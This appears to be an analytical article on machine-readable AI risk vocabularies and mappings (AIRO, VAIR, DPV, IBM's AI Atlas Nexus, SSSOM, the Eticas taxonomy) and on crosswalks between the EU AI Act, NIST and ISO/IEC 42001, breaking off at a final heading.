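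The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with NIST AI 600-1 and the EU code, are written for people to read. A person can cite "cyber offense" by document, version and page, but a SKOS mapping needs an identifier for each of the two categories it links. Anyone who wants to map OpenAI's category therefore has to create an identifier for it and decide which sentences of OpenAI's policy the identifier refers to. OpenAI would have no duty to keep that identifier up to date, and might not know the identifier exists when it next rewrites the definition.

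## The case for one shared vocabulary

If all organisations used one open vocabulary, nobody would need to invent addresses for another organisation's categories. Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit, Declan O'Sullivan and Dave Lewis of Trinity College Dublin have tried to provide one. They built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), then brought both into the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a larger project that a W3C community group maintains.

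The argument for a shared vocabulary starts with the paperwork that the EU AI Act requires. A company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market (the "provider") has to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, inform the organisations that use the system (the "deployers") and in many cases register it in an EU database. These tasks need many of the same facts, and the facts change whenever the system or its use changes.

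If a provider sells a recruitment tool to forty employers, each employer might read the provider's PDF and enter the risks into its own register in its own words. An authority that later collects the registers would have to work out whether "unfair screening" in one means the same as "shortlisting bias" in another. With a common vocabulary, the provider could write one record, the employers' software could copy it, and the authority could search all the copies with a single query. The online guide *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)* describes tools that can "both import and export information meant to be shared with stakeholders", including users, providers and authorities.

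The builders also expect a shared vocabulary to help auditors. Golpayegani (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* that standard records would allow "tracking and verification of claims regarding risk management". This would mainly benefit conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements.

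The Act relies on technical standards to fill in the details of its requirements, but Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the standards' terms and definitions don't always agree with the Act's. A vocabulary that records the source of each definition would at least show readers which one a company was using. If the same vocabulary also covered data protection law, a company could describe a system once for both laws.

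This is a strong case for exchanging records, provided that the provider, the employers and the authority all use the vocabulary, and that it has categories for the risks they want to exchange records about.

### How AIRO and VAIR divide the work

AIRO is a framework for describing an AI system and its risks. It has 56 classes, which are kinds of thing such as "AI system", "deployer" and "risk source". Its 61 object properties are relations between two things, such as "has purpose" or "has risk", and its three data properties attach plain values such as dates. Ten of the classes, nine of the object properties and all three data properties come from existing vocabularies, including DPV.

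The risk half of AIRO is a chain in which a risk source gives rise to a risk, the risk has a consequence, and the consequence has an impact. In a hospital, biased training data (the source) might lead a triage tool to misjudge some patients (the risk), who then wait too long (the consequence) and become sicker (the impact). A control, such as a check by a nurse, can apply at any point in the chain. Golpayegani and colleagues separated impacts from consequences because ISO's risk standards focus on an organisation's objectives, while the Act focuses on people's health, safety and rights.

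VAIR supplies the lists of categories that go into this framework. At first the team kept everything in one ontology, but it became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. They therefore moved the lists, which they expected to keep growing, into a separate vocabulary. VAIR has 402 classes:

| Part of VAIR | Classes | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology | 104 | 32 capabilities, 23 components, 17 techniques, 13 types of system, 10 lifecycle phases, 5 outputs, 4 modalities |
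| Use of AI | 148 | 118 purposes, 11 domains, 19 categories for automation and human control |
| Risk | 80 | 44 risk sources, 20 controls, 7 areas of impact, 5 impacts, 4 consequences |
| People and organisations | 34 | 17 types of operator, 17 types of people whom AI affects |
| Documents and standards | 36 | 23 standards, 13 types of document |

Only a fifth of the "Vocabulary of AI Risks" is about risk in the narrow sense. Its largest list covers purposes, because whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends mostly on what people use it for.

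The team looked for definitions in the Act first and used ISO standards where the Act had none. Of the 19 definitions AIRO takes from such sources, eight come from ISO 31073 (a risk management vocabulary), five from Article 3 of the Act, five from two ISO/IEC documents on AI, and one from an EU regulation on standards. "AI provider" therefore has its legal meaning, while "risk source" has ISO's. The data link each of these classes to its source, so an auditor can look up the original wording. About half of AIRO's classes are outside this group and the ten borrowed ones, and the team largely worded those definitions itself. They include "risk", which the Act and ISO define differently. VAIR also draws on a taxonomy from AI Watch, a European Commission research service.

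VAIR's entries are both SKOS concepts and classes, so people can use them in two ways. A university that runs an exam-monitoring tool can give the concept "Education" as the tool's domain, just as a librarian would assign a subject heading. If the university has a purpose of its own, such as "check that students stay in the room", it can give that purpose a local name and declare it a member of VAIR's class "detecting prohibited behaviour during test". With an ordinary SKOS vocabulary, the university would have to create that class separately.

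VAIR's classes also imply more than SKOS concepts do. VAIR arranges them with subclass links, which mean that every member of a class is also a member of every class above it. If an editor put wheels under cars and cars under vehicles, the hierarchy would imply that wheels are vehicles. Software that looks only for SKOS "broader" links would also need instructions to read the subclass links.

### From a failed identity check to category identifiers

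Golpayegani and colleagues tested the two vocabularies on an invented exam-monitoring tool and on two real systems from the AIAAIC Repository. One of the real systems, Uber's Real Time ID check (incident AIAAIC0756), used facial recognition to confirm that only the registered driver was using an account. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and their driver and vehicle licences. It reportedly failed particularly for drivers from ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups, who lost their work unfairly.

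To turn these facts into a record, the team first labels each one by hand with an AIRO class, such as "domain" or "purpose". If VAIR has the exact item, they use its VAIR identifier. If VAIR has only a class that the item belongs to, they keep a local name and declare the item a member of that class. The table applies this method to Uber's check. It is reconstructed from the categories that AIRO and VAIR publish, so the team's own file may differ.

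| Fact | Relation in AIRO | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Uber uses the check to manage its drivers | isAppliedWithinDomain | `vair:Employment` |
| The check confirms who is using the account | hasPurpose | `vair:IdentiftyingIndividuals` |
| Two failures in a row end the driver's contract | hasPurpose | `vair:MakingContractTerminationDecision` |
| Uber operates the check | isDeployedBy | `ex:uber`, a member of `airo:AIDeployer` |
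| The check affects drivers | hasAISubject | `ex:driver`, a member of `airo:AISubject` |
| The check may reject the genuine driver | hasRisk | `ex:failedMatch`, a member of `airo:Risk` |

The prefixes "vair:" and "airo:" stand for permanent web addresses that anyone can cite, while "ex:" marks names that exist only in this record. ("Identiftying" is VAIR's spelling, and anyone who cites the category has to copy it.)

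An authority with similar records from many companies could search them for every system used in employment that helps to end contracts. It would find Uber's check even if Uber had filed it under "account security". Golpayegani and colleagues have also written automated tests for high-risk systems and queries that assemble risk-management and technical documents from such records. They judge that Uber's check could count as high-risk under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers AI for decisions about the terms of work relationships.

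But some searches would go wrong. *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, places "making contract termination decision" under "assessment", although it has a separate branch for "decision making" that includes decisions to grant or revoke public assistance. A search of that branch for all systems that make decisions about people would therefore miss Uber's system. The contract category also appears twice on the page under the same identifier. One entry limits it to work contracts, and the other only repeats the name.

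The most serious problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that VAIR lists risk sources, consequences and impacts but has no list of risks. In the exam-monitoring example, the team had to name a risk themselves, "inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin". Another provider might call the same risk "demographic error", and a search for either name would miss the other. The authority could still connect the two records if both providers had cited the same risk source or impact. Otherwise it would have to read and interpret them, which the vocabulary was supposed to make unnecessary.

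### How both vocabularies entered DPV

Researchers can't promise to maintain a vocabulary forever, and the online version of VAIR is still an "unofficial draft". DPV gave AIRO and VAIR a more permanent home. It began in 2019 in an EU-funded research project, according to Dublin Core, and was mainly meant to describe how organisations handle personal data. The Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group (DPVCG) develops it in open meetings and on GitHub.

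While building AIRO and VAIR, Golpayegani and colleagues noticed that several of their concepts, such as "data", overlapped with DPV's, so they asked the DPV group to consider covering AI. The group agreed to widen DPV's scope and divide it into modules called extensions. It then accepted concepts from AIRO and VAIR for two new extensions, one on AI and one on the EU AI Act, and for the existing extensions on technology and risk. The researchers say that DPV had never before taken in a major outside resource. They consider the group's approval an extra test of their work, because members had to agree that each concept was relevant to the whole vocabulary as well as correct.

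The test was real, but few people seem to have been involved. The AI extension lists seven contributors, four of them at Trinity College Dublin, and the EU AI Act extension lists five, three of them at Trinity. Golpayegani and Pandit are on both lists. The other contributors come from universities and small companies, and none is affiliated with a regulator or a frontier AI developer. Other members may have helped make the decisions without being listed. Still, the agreement was among people who build vocabularies, and the organisations that would have to exchange the records have not yet agreed to anything.

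SKOS is a full W3C standard, but both extensions carry a notice that they are not W3C standards and are not on track to become standards. The W3C hosts community groups, but according to the DPVCG's page, such groups do not necessarily represent the views of W3C members or staff.

### What DPV contains

DPV 2.3, released in February 2026, has 9,982 concepts, according to DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026). More than half of them (5,283) are locations. About a tenth of DPV deals with AI or risk, with 257 concepts in the AI extension, 565 in the risk extension and 191 in the EU AI Act extension. DPV's entries, like VAIR's, are both SKOS concepts and classes. This has been the default since version 2.0, according to DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.0* (2024), and the group also publishes an OWL version.

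The AI extension describes a technology in three layers. *AI Technology Concepts* (Golpayegani and Pandit, 2026) gives the example of unlocking a phone, where a neural network is the *technique*, face recognition is the *capability*, and confirming the owner's identity is the *purpose*. Face recognition could also serve another purpose, such as picking people out of a crowd, so a record that listed only the capability would omit the purpose, which matters most for the risk. The extension also sorts AI risks into six groups: data, security attacks, models, AI systems, users and bias. The bias group, for example, has separate categories for bias from labelling, unrepresentative samples and the choice of algorithm.

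Many lists of AI risks mix harms with causes. The risk extension handles this by using one list of events and having each record state whether an event was a source, a risk, a consequence or an impact. *Risk Extension* (Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human error. When a programmer introduces a bug, human error is the source of a risk. When a user accidentally deletes important data, human error is the risk itself, and a badly designed screen may be the source. This is more flexible than a fixed division into causes and harms, but anyone who counts cases has to check the role as well as the category, because a total for "human error" would otherwise combine causes with their effects.

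The extension also has categories for recording whether an incident was deliberate or accidental, whether it is ongoing, and whether a report is preliminary or final. A record can also include an identifier that several organisations use for the same incident, which would help prevent double-counting in a database when both the developer and the user report it.

Its likelihood scales need more care. In the March 2025 version, "low likelihood" covers values from 0 to 0.25 on the three-level scale but only from 0.1 to 0.25 on the seven-level scale. Two companies could therefore cite the same identifier and mean different ranges. Esteves and colleagues also allow users to change the suggested values. That suits a company's internal risk assessment but makes comparisons between companies unreliable unless each one publishes its scale.

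The EU AI Act extension follows the text of the law closely. Version 2.3 added a category for each high-risk use in Annex III and each of eight prohibited practices. One of these categories, `HighRiskAISystem-AnnexIII-4-b`, represents the clause that may apply to Uber's check. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, 2026) includes categories for serious incidents, levels of risk and biometric verification, which means comparing a person's biometric data with data they provided earlier. The biometric verification category describes Uber's check more precisely than VAIR's "identifying individuals". A regulator and a company that both cited these categories would know they were discussing the same clause, though they might still disagree about whether it applied.

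The EU also has an official AI vocabulary, the AI Taxonomy. *Taxonomies*, the Publications Office of the EU's catalogue of classifications, describes it as a hierarchy of AI systems, models and approaches for use cases within the European Commission. The Commission's digital services department (DIGIT) owns the taxonomy and decides its scope, while the Publications Office maintains and publishes it. Version 2.3 of DPV added techniques, capabilities and types of system from this taxonomy. The taxonomy can help people agree on what "computer vision" is, but its stated scope doesn't include risks or harms.

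The same catalogue includes a classification with stronger official backing, the Combined Nomenclature for goods. The Commission uses it for customs duties and reissues it each year by regulation, so importers have a legal reason to use the right code. The catalogue gives no comparable legal basis for the AI Taxonomy, and DPV has none.

### Which risks are missing

VAIR lists 44 risk sources but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts. A provider can therefore be quite specific about where a risk comes from, but has to describe the resulting harm very broadly or create its own categories. The AIAAIC Repository's taxonomy has 69 subtypes of harm. Golpayegani and Pandit also helped write that taxonomy, so they knew about the finer distinctions, but anyone who wants to use them has to look outside VAIR.

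DPV makes up for part of this, since a record can use an event from the risk extension as an impact. Version 2.3 added "deception", "exploitation" and "unfavourable treatment", among others. "Unfavourable treatment" might describe what happened to Uber's drivers. A company that needs detailed categories of harm would do better with DPV than with VAIR alone.

Neither helps much in describing the risks that frontier developers track. Golpayegani and colleagues covered AI systems but not general-purpose models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the Act sets out a different process for managing their risks. AIRO has a class for a general-purpose model, so a record can show that a system contains one, but AIRO was never meant to describe the risks that the model's developer has to assess.

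DPV goes slightly further, because its EU AI Act extension defines "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. But it lists no narrower categories under that term. A developer citing DPV for the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice would have to give them all the same identifier, and nobody could then search for just one, such as cyber offence. Planned work on the extension includes more concepts and guidance for general-purpose models and for the code.

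The AI extension's category for security attacks doesn't fill the gap, because all four attacks it lists target AI systems. Attackers trick a model (adversarial attacks and model evasion), corrupt its training data (data poisoning) or extract information about that data (model inversion). Ransomware that a criminal writes with a chatbot therefore doesn't belong in this category.

VAIR's builders reply that they limited its scope to the concepts they needed for their own tasks, such as identifying high-risk systems and producing documentation. They considered a complete and generally accepted taxonomy impractical because so many lists already exist and because agreement would require the people affected to take part. VAIR's licence allows anyone to add narrower categories, and the builders expect others to create versions for particular sectors or technologies.

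This is a reasonable defence of VAIR's design. Somebody could add "cyber offence" and "loss of control" under DPV's "systemic risk" in an afternoon without changing the framework. Writing a definition of "loss of control" that OpenAI, its competitors and the EU all accept would be harder. The builders rightly say that this requires the parties to take part. It also means that no shared vocabulary for frontier risks exists yet, though their framework could hold one.

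### Who has used the vocabularies

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for evidence that AIRO and VAIR are used in works that cite their first articles on AIRO (2022) and VAIR (2023). They searched Google Scholar in July 2026 and excluded duplicates, works not in English, works without an accessible full text, and Golpayegani's own works. They report analysing 121 works, of which 63 cite the AIRO article and 58 cite the VAIR article. Ten works are in both groups, so the total is probably 111 distinct works.

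Most of these works mention the vocabularies without using them. The largest category is "related work", with 36 citations for AIRO and 23 for VAIR. By the team's count, 22 works reused AIRO and 8 reused VAIR, about a third of the works citing AIRO and a seventh of those citing VAIR. These figures overstate the exchange of data, because the team counted a work as reuse even if its authors only took ideas from the list of concepts and didn't import the machine-readable file. In another 17 cases, people reused the team's interpretation of the Act. That suggests the legal analysis is useful, but reusing it doesn't require citing a category identifier.

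Only two works, the Eticas taxonomy and an ontology for assessing effects on fundamental rights, reused AIRO through DPV. Pandit co-wrote the ontology, which remained in the count because the team excluded only Golpayegani's self-citations. The Eticas taxonomy is therefore the only independent example of reuse through DPV, which was meant to be the shared vocabulary.

The survey names two industrial research groups as users, IBM Research and Nokia Bell Labs. IBM reused AIRO in its own risk tools, while the Nokia researchers mostly used the team's method for deciding whether a system is high-risk. In one paper, the Nokia researchers also put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for language models that analysed incidents. The survey names no regulator or frontier developer as a user. The nearest case is a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for reporting flaws in general-purpose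 AI, which drew on VAIR to label the reports. This suggests that some of VAIR's categories are useful beyond the systems it was designed for, although the reporting system is a proposal, not one that a regulator or company already uses.

A search of academic citations could easily miss a company that uses AIRO internally or an authority that is testing DPV. But the modest figures are more believable because they come from the vocabularies' builders, who have an interest in finding uptake and would have had every reason to mention public adoption by a regulator or a leading AI company.

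The builders acknowledge that they tested AIRO and VAIR on only a few examples. They cite reuse by researchers and industry, and review by DPV's community group, as further evidence that the vocabularies work in practice. This shows that people outside the team can understand AIRO and build on it. But the main claim is that a provider can send a risk record to a deployer or an authority, who can use it without retyping or reinterpreting it. To test that, two organisations would have to exchange a real record, and the survey reports no such exchange.

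They also argue that AIRO and VAIR remain useful outside DPV, since a small vocabulary with one purpose is easier to reuse. The survey supports this, but keeping the vocabularies separate makes it harder to have a single shared one. "AI deployer" now has one identifier in AIRO and another in DPV's EU AI Act extension, with essentially the same definition. If a provider cites the first and an authority searches for the second, the search will miss the provider's citation until someone records that the two are equivalent.

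## The case for many vocabularies joined by mappings

One mapping between the two identifiers for "AI deployer" would let a single search cover both AIRO and DPV. Some people who build AI risk lists want to handle every difference between lists this way. Researchers, engineers, auditors and governments would each keep the list that suits their work, and typed mappings (exact, close, broad, narrow or related) would translate between them.

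Galdon Clavell and colleagues defend this position in their paper on the Eticas taxonomy. They argue that each way of dividing the field suits a different group of users, so "the ecosystem needs multiple frameworks, not convergence on one".

Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Risk Atlas* that an organisation that has already sorted its models, tests and datasets under one list will find it hard to adopt another, because it would have to sort everything again. With a mapping, it could leave its records as they are and still answer questions that use another list's categories.

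Mappings also need much less agreement than a single vocabulary. OpenAI and the EU could keep their slightly different definitions of "loss of control", and a third party could record how the two compare. But somebody has to write the mappings and keep them correct, and software has to be able to combine them.

### The arithmetic of a hub

A crosswalk is a table of mappings between two whole frameworks. If each of the 74 frameworks in the MIT repository had a crosswalk to every other, there would be 74 × 73 ÷ 2 = 2,701 crosswalks. If each had a crosswalk to one common hub instead, 74 would be enough. Without a hub, adding a 75th framework would require 74 new crosswalks, and revising one of the existing 74 would mean rechecking 73. With a hub, either change would involve only one crosswalk.

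A hub also reduces the number of individual comparisons. The repository's 1,725 entries form almost 1.5 million pairs, while comparing each entry with a hub of 70 categories, the size of the Eticas taxonomy, would take about 120,000 comparisons. Most pairs in either total are obviously unrelated and would take no time, but the hub would still save most of the work.

These figures hold only if software can join a crosswalk into the hub with a crosswalk out of it and get a usable translation. That depends on the types of mapping in each crosswalk.

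### How AI Atlas Nexus stores its mappings

AI Atlas Nexus is IBM's open-source collection of AI risk lists and the mappings between them. In *Risk Atlas Nexus*, which describes the system under its earlier name, Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) count nine risk taxonomies. The sources named in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* include IBM's own AI Risk Atlas, the MIT repository, NIST's generative AI profile, the AILuminate benchmark, the top ten security risks for language-model applications from the software security organisation OWASP, and a control framework from the company Credo. The copy that IBM loaded for the guide in November 2025 contained 556 risks. Nexus now also includes the Eticas taxonomy.

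All of these lists share one schema, a fixed set of fields that each record can have. IBM's *Class*, the reference page for risks in the schema, takes its definition of a risk from AIRO. A risk record can list the taxonomy that defines the risk, the group it belongs to, the actions that reduce it and the controls that detect it. Records of incidents and benchmarks can also link to the risk. Five more fields hold mappings, one for each SKOS mapping type. A user who looks up NIST's "confabulation" can therefore find related risks in other lists, such as IBM's "hallucination", and then the tests and controls attached to them.

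The schema gives the records a common form but doesn't change each list's categories, so Nexus isn't a hub of the kind counted above. Many of its lists map directly to one another. MIT's subdomain on toxic content, for instance, links to categories from AILuminate, Credo and IBM. Nine lists need at most 36 crosswalks, which is manageable, but linking all 74 frameworks this way would require the full 2,701.

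IBM keeps the mappings in a format called SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. Each mapping is a row in a table. It has a subject, an object, a "predicate" that gives the type of mapping, and information about where the mapping came from. Here is an invented row, turned on its side, for OpenAI's "cyber offense" and the broader MIT subdomain 4.2:

| Field | Value | Status in SSSOM |
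|---|---|---|
| Subject | An identifier for OpenAI's "cyber offense" | Optional |
| Predicate | skos:broadMatch | Required |
| Object | An identifier for MIT's 4.2 | Optional |
| Justification | Manual curation | Required |
| Author | The person who made the mapping | Optional |
| Reviewer | The person who checked it | Optional |
| Source versions | The editions of both lists | Optional |
| Confidence | 0.9 | Optional |
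| Comment | "4.2 also covers small attacks and all other weapons" | Optional |

The justification records how somebody arrived at the mapping, for example by expert judgement or by matching identical names. An auditor would also want the author, the reviewer and the vocabulary versions, but a row without them is still valid SSSOM. Such a row would not show whom to ask about the mapping, or whether the mapper had used an edition of MIT's list with 23 subdomains or one with 24.

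SSSOM also has a field for negating a mapping. If a developer and a regulator both use the name "cyber risk" for different things, a negated exact match would show anyone about to link the two categories that they aren't equivalent.

### How people and software propose mappings

IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes three ways to draft mappings for a new list. A contributor can write them by hand, use software that compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and suggests pairs of risks with similar meanings, or use a language model to classify whether two risks might be related. IBM labels the automatic methods experimental and calls human verification "essential". After checking the mappings, the contributor converts them into the format that Nexus loads.

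IBM's sample code runs the language model at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets its answers vary, so the same two lists could produce different proposed mappings on different runs. A careful reviewer would remove the bad proposals but would not see a good mapping that the model missed.

The justification field can also record whether embeddings were used to decide a match or only to suggest candidates. Mapping Commons' *Semantic Mapping Vocabulary*, a list of codes for that field, has a separate code for each case, so an auditor can tell whether anything besides a similarity score supports the mapping.

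The data in the *Quickstart* are of mixed quality. Some of the mappings seem right. For example, IBM's "impact on the environment" is an exact match for NIST's "environmental impacts", and IBM's "evasion attack", in which somebody slightly alters an input to make a model give a wrong result, has a broad match in NIST's "information security".

The mappings for AILuminate's "violent crimes" are less convincing. Four of its 18 related matches are repeats, and one of the others is OWASP's "sensitive information disclosure", which has no obvious connection to violent crime. NIST's area for violent and hateful content is both a close match and a related match for AILuminate's "hate". SKOS allows both, but a user can't tell which one the mappers meant.

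"Related" also has two meanings in these data. IBM's "toxic output" is related to AILuminate's "violent crimes", a similar kind of risk, and to MIT's value "post-deployment", which records when a risk occurs. A program that follows related matches to find similar risks would go from toxic output to "post-deployment" and on to 40 other IBM risks, including plagiarism and effects on jobs.

### What Eticas maps to

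Eticas arranges its risks in three levels, with 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. The category "bias and fairness", for example, contains the sub-group "outcome disparities", which contains the subcategory "disparate impact on protected groups". Eticas defines the subcategories by how auditors would test them, splitting a risk if they would need two different methods to assess it and merging two risks if they would always test them together.

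The taxonomy is smaller as a public hub, because outsiders can cite only the 32 of its 70 subcategories that have public pages. Eticas keeps the other 38 internal until their definitions and mappings are stable. It also sells audits and keeps most of its testing method private.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues map the taxonomy to 18 frameworks, which they divide into three tiers:

| Tier | Frameworks | Purpose of the mappings |
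|---|---|---|
| Compliance (7) | EU AI Act; ISO/IEC 42001; AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents; the Council of Europe's AI convention; IEEE 7001, 7002 and 7003 | To give a legal or certification reason for a test |
| Reference (7) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; NIST AI 600-1; OECD principles; TC260; OWASP's list for AI agents; the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for AI agents; IEEE 2894 | To show agreement with established practice |
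| Academic and vocabulary (4) | MIT repository; AIR 2024; IBM's AI Risk Atlas; DPV | To connect with research and other vocabularies |

The tiers add information that SKOS mapping types leave out. SKOS records a close match to Article 10 of the EU AI Act the same way as a close match to an MIT subdomain, but only the first connects a risk to a legal duty.

The entry for disparate impact has ten mappings to eight frameworks, none of them exact. Nine are close matches and one is a broad match, to NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization". Avoiding exact matches helps preserve the distinctions in other frameworks. For example, two of the close matches are to separate MIT subdomains, 1.1 and 1.3. If Eticas had called both exact, software would infer that the two subdomains were equivalent, even though MIT chose to separate them.

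The nine close matches still cover different relationships. One links to Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which deals with bias in the data for high-risk systems, and another to Article 5(1)(c), which bans social scoring. Galdon Clavell and colleagues themselves call the ban "a distinct and narrower anchor". A narrow match would have shown users this difference, but two close matches make the articles look equally relevant.

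They also tested the taxonomy in the opposite direction, starting from the twelve areas in NIST AI 600-1, and found that Eticas has no category for intellectual property. A table of which frameworks include each Eticas category can't show this gap, because a missing category has no row. They left intellectual property unmapped instead of recording a weak match, so users know to look elsewhere for copyright and patents.

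The mappings expose gaps in other frameworks too. Eticas's category for bias has a close or exact match in 12 of the 18 frameworks, but its category for AI agents has one in only five. The EU AI Act has only weaker matches for the agent category, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none. An auditor can see from the table that checking an AI agent against those two documents would miss some risks. The mappings are useful for this even if nobody converts records between lists.

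### What follows from an exact match

Eticas was less cautious with "PII leakage", the exposure of personally identifiable information. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list it as an exact match for four outside items: control A.6 in AIUC-1 ("Prevent PII leakage"), MIT's subdomain on privacy leaks, a clause on personal data in AIR 2024, and IBM's "revealing personal information in output". They record no mappings among the four, but SKOS supplies them:

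1. "PII leakage" is an exact match for control A.6.
2. Exact match holds in both directions, so A.6 is an exact match for "PII leakage".
3. "PII leakage" is an exact match for MIT's subdomain.
4. Exact match is transitive, so A.6 is an exact match for MIT's subdomain.

The same reasoning links every pair among the four items, which makes six new exact matches. Suppose one company records that it passed control A.6, which shows that it prevents privacy leaks, and another records a leak under MIT's subdomain. Anyone who searches the joined records for privacy leaks will get both and count the passed control as a leak.

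MIT's subdomain also seems broader than the others, because it includes systems that correctly infer private facts. A shop's software might work out from a customer's purchases that she is ill and use this to set her prices, without revealing it to anyone. The chain of inference across the mappings would still place this case under IBM's "revealing personal information in output".

The mapping to A.6 also breaks Galdon Clavell and colleagues' own rule against equating a harm with a control. A close match would have stopped the chain, and recording A.6 as a control *for* PII leakage would be better still. Eticas has since broadened and renamed the concept, so the other exact matches also need to be rechecked.

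The Nexus schema has separate fields for actions and controls, but its mapping fields accept a link to anything, so the schema would not prevent an exact match between a risk and a control. SSSOM has optional fields for the type of each item in a mapping. A publisher could fill these in and reject such matches.

Mistakes spread further when software goes beyond SKOS and applies SSSOM's rules for combining mappings. *OxO2* (Harmse, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a mapping browser for biology that applies all 22 of these rules. Several of them carry any type of mapping across an exact match. For example, under a rule that SKOS doesn't include, if A has a broad match in B, and B is an exact match for C, then A has a broad match in C.

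"PII leakage" also has a close match to NIST's "data privacy", a close match to a DPV category, and a narrow match to Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. Under SSSOM's rules, software would infer a mapping between each of these three items and each of the four exact matches, which adds 12 more mappings. In total, Eticas mapped the concept to seven outside items, which form 21 pairs. Software would infer a mapping for 18 of those pairs without anyone having compared the two items directly.

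For disparate impact, by contrast, software can't conclude anything about any of the 45 pairs formed by its ten outside items, because close matches don't chain with each other or with a broad match. These cautious mappings do avoid false equivalences. An auditor who wanted to move findings from MIT's 1.1 to IBM's category for fairness could use Eticas to find the likely category, but would then have to compare the two definitions themselves.

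The table shows what software can conclude about list A and list B when it knows only how each maps to the hub.

| From list A to the hub | From the hub to list B | Conclusion about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | Exact match |
| Exact | Close, broad or narrow | The same type as from the hub to B, under SSSOM's rules |
| Broad | Broad | Broad match under SSSOM's rules, nothing in SKOS |
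| Broad | Narrow | Nothing |
| Close | Close | Nothing |

SSSOM's *Applying Chaining Rules* treats broad matches as transitive, which Miles and Bechhofer chose not to do in SKOS. This brings back the problem of concluding that a wheel is a kind of vehicle because it is part of a car.

A broad match followed by a narrow match would be common in a hub with large categories. OpenAI's "cyber offense" has a broad match in MIT's 4.2, and 4.2 could have a narrow match in another list's "autonomous weapons". Both fit inside 4.2 but have little else in common. Harmse and colleagues built their browser partly because its predecessor returned links of this kind, which had no clear meaning.

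A hub with narrow categories would allow more exact matches, but it would take more work to build and would still have to accommodate lists with broad categories. So 74 crosswalks to the hub can replace 2,701 between pairs of lists only where most of the mappings are exact. Elsewhere the hub narrows down the candidate matches, but a person still has to compare the two lists.

Biologists have joined their vocabularies for much longer, and they have some useful safeguards. SSSOM's *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge two concepts if they are an exact match but not if they are a close match. NCBO's *BioPortal Mappings* describes a mapping service for biomedical vocabularies that records only a close match when its software finds terms with nearly identical names. The service records an exact match when the same identifier appears in both vocabularies.

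Harmse and colleagues also label every inferred mapping and store the steps that led to it. If A.6 turned up in a search for leaks, a user could trace the result back to Eticas's mapping and report the error. They acknowledge that logic can't correct a false mapping. If somebody records "enlarged heart" as an exact match for "enlarged trigeminal ganglion" (a cluster of nerve cells in the head), the software will draw conclusions that follow logically but make no biological sense. But reviewers only have to check the mappings people wrote, which for "PII leakage" means seven instead of 25.

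### Crosswalks between laws and standards

Companies that follow several sets of AI rules often use a table that matches the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to the functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the articles of the EU AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that such crosswalks can fail without anyone noticing, because the table hides differences between the three documents.

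The EU AI Act is binding law, NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard with certification. An ISO certificate shows that a company runs a proper management system, but it doesn't show that a particular high-risk AI system meets the Act. Under Article 40, conformity with certain European standards will create a legal presumption that a system complies. Dhiman warns that until those standards are available, a company that treats its ISO certificate as proof of compliance is making a category error that could leave it liable.

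The documents also cover different things. The Act covers AI systems and the companies that provide or use them, NIST's framework covers the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard covers the organisation. A bank could have an excellent policy on data quality and still train its credit-scoring model on data that fail Article 10. A crosswalk row that pairs the policy with Article 10 would not show the failure.

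Finally, the two documents use different concepts of risk. The Act classifies systems mainly by listing uses, so a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk because Annex III includes that use. Under NIST's framework, the bank would measure the risk in context and might find that little remains after its safeguards. Both results can be correct, but a crosswalk that equates "high risk" in the two documents would make one of them look wrong.

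NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists user-submitted crosswalks and warns that a listing doesn't mean either of the mapped documents fully covers the other. In its own crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, NIST lists the function "govern" beside clauses on leadership, integration, design and evaluation. The rows don't show whether the two sides are equivalent, overlap or merely support each other, so a company that treats them as equivalent is making its own assumption.

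SKOS mapping types would help a little, because readers may take an unlabeled mapping to mean more than "related match." But the company wants to know whether meeting one requirement counts as evidence of meeting another, and no SKOS type expresses that.

Dhiman proposes a taxonomy that compares the documents by purpose, scope, concept of risk, required controls and accepted evidence. It groups the content that all three share into eight governance domains, such as data governance and human oversight. Each control stays linked to the clause, function and article it came from, and to the evidence for it. The bank could then file one bias test under data governance and link it to all three documents.

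The bank would also keep all three risk assessments separate, so that a low score from its own measurements could never replace the legal classification. Separate layers make updates easier. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. A company with this structure would have to change the dates, but not the domains or the links between them.

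The criticism is convincing because each of the three differences could lead a company to make a specific mistake. There is less evidence for the remedy. Dhiman derived it from documents and worked through two examples, a system that sorts medical images and one that scores credit, but acknowledges that it still needs testing in real organisations. Dhiman also keeps the conflicting answers on "high risk" as they are instead of translating between them. That is sensible, but it means that a regulator can't read a legal classification from a company's NIST assessment, however good the crosswalk is.

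A loose crosswalk works well for finding everything about biased data in the three documents, but it starts to fail when people use it to decide whether they have met a duty.

### Whether the mappings are accurate

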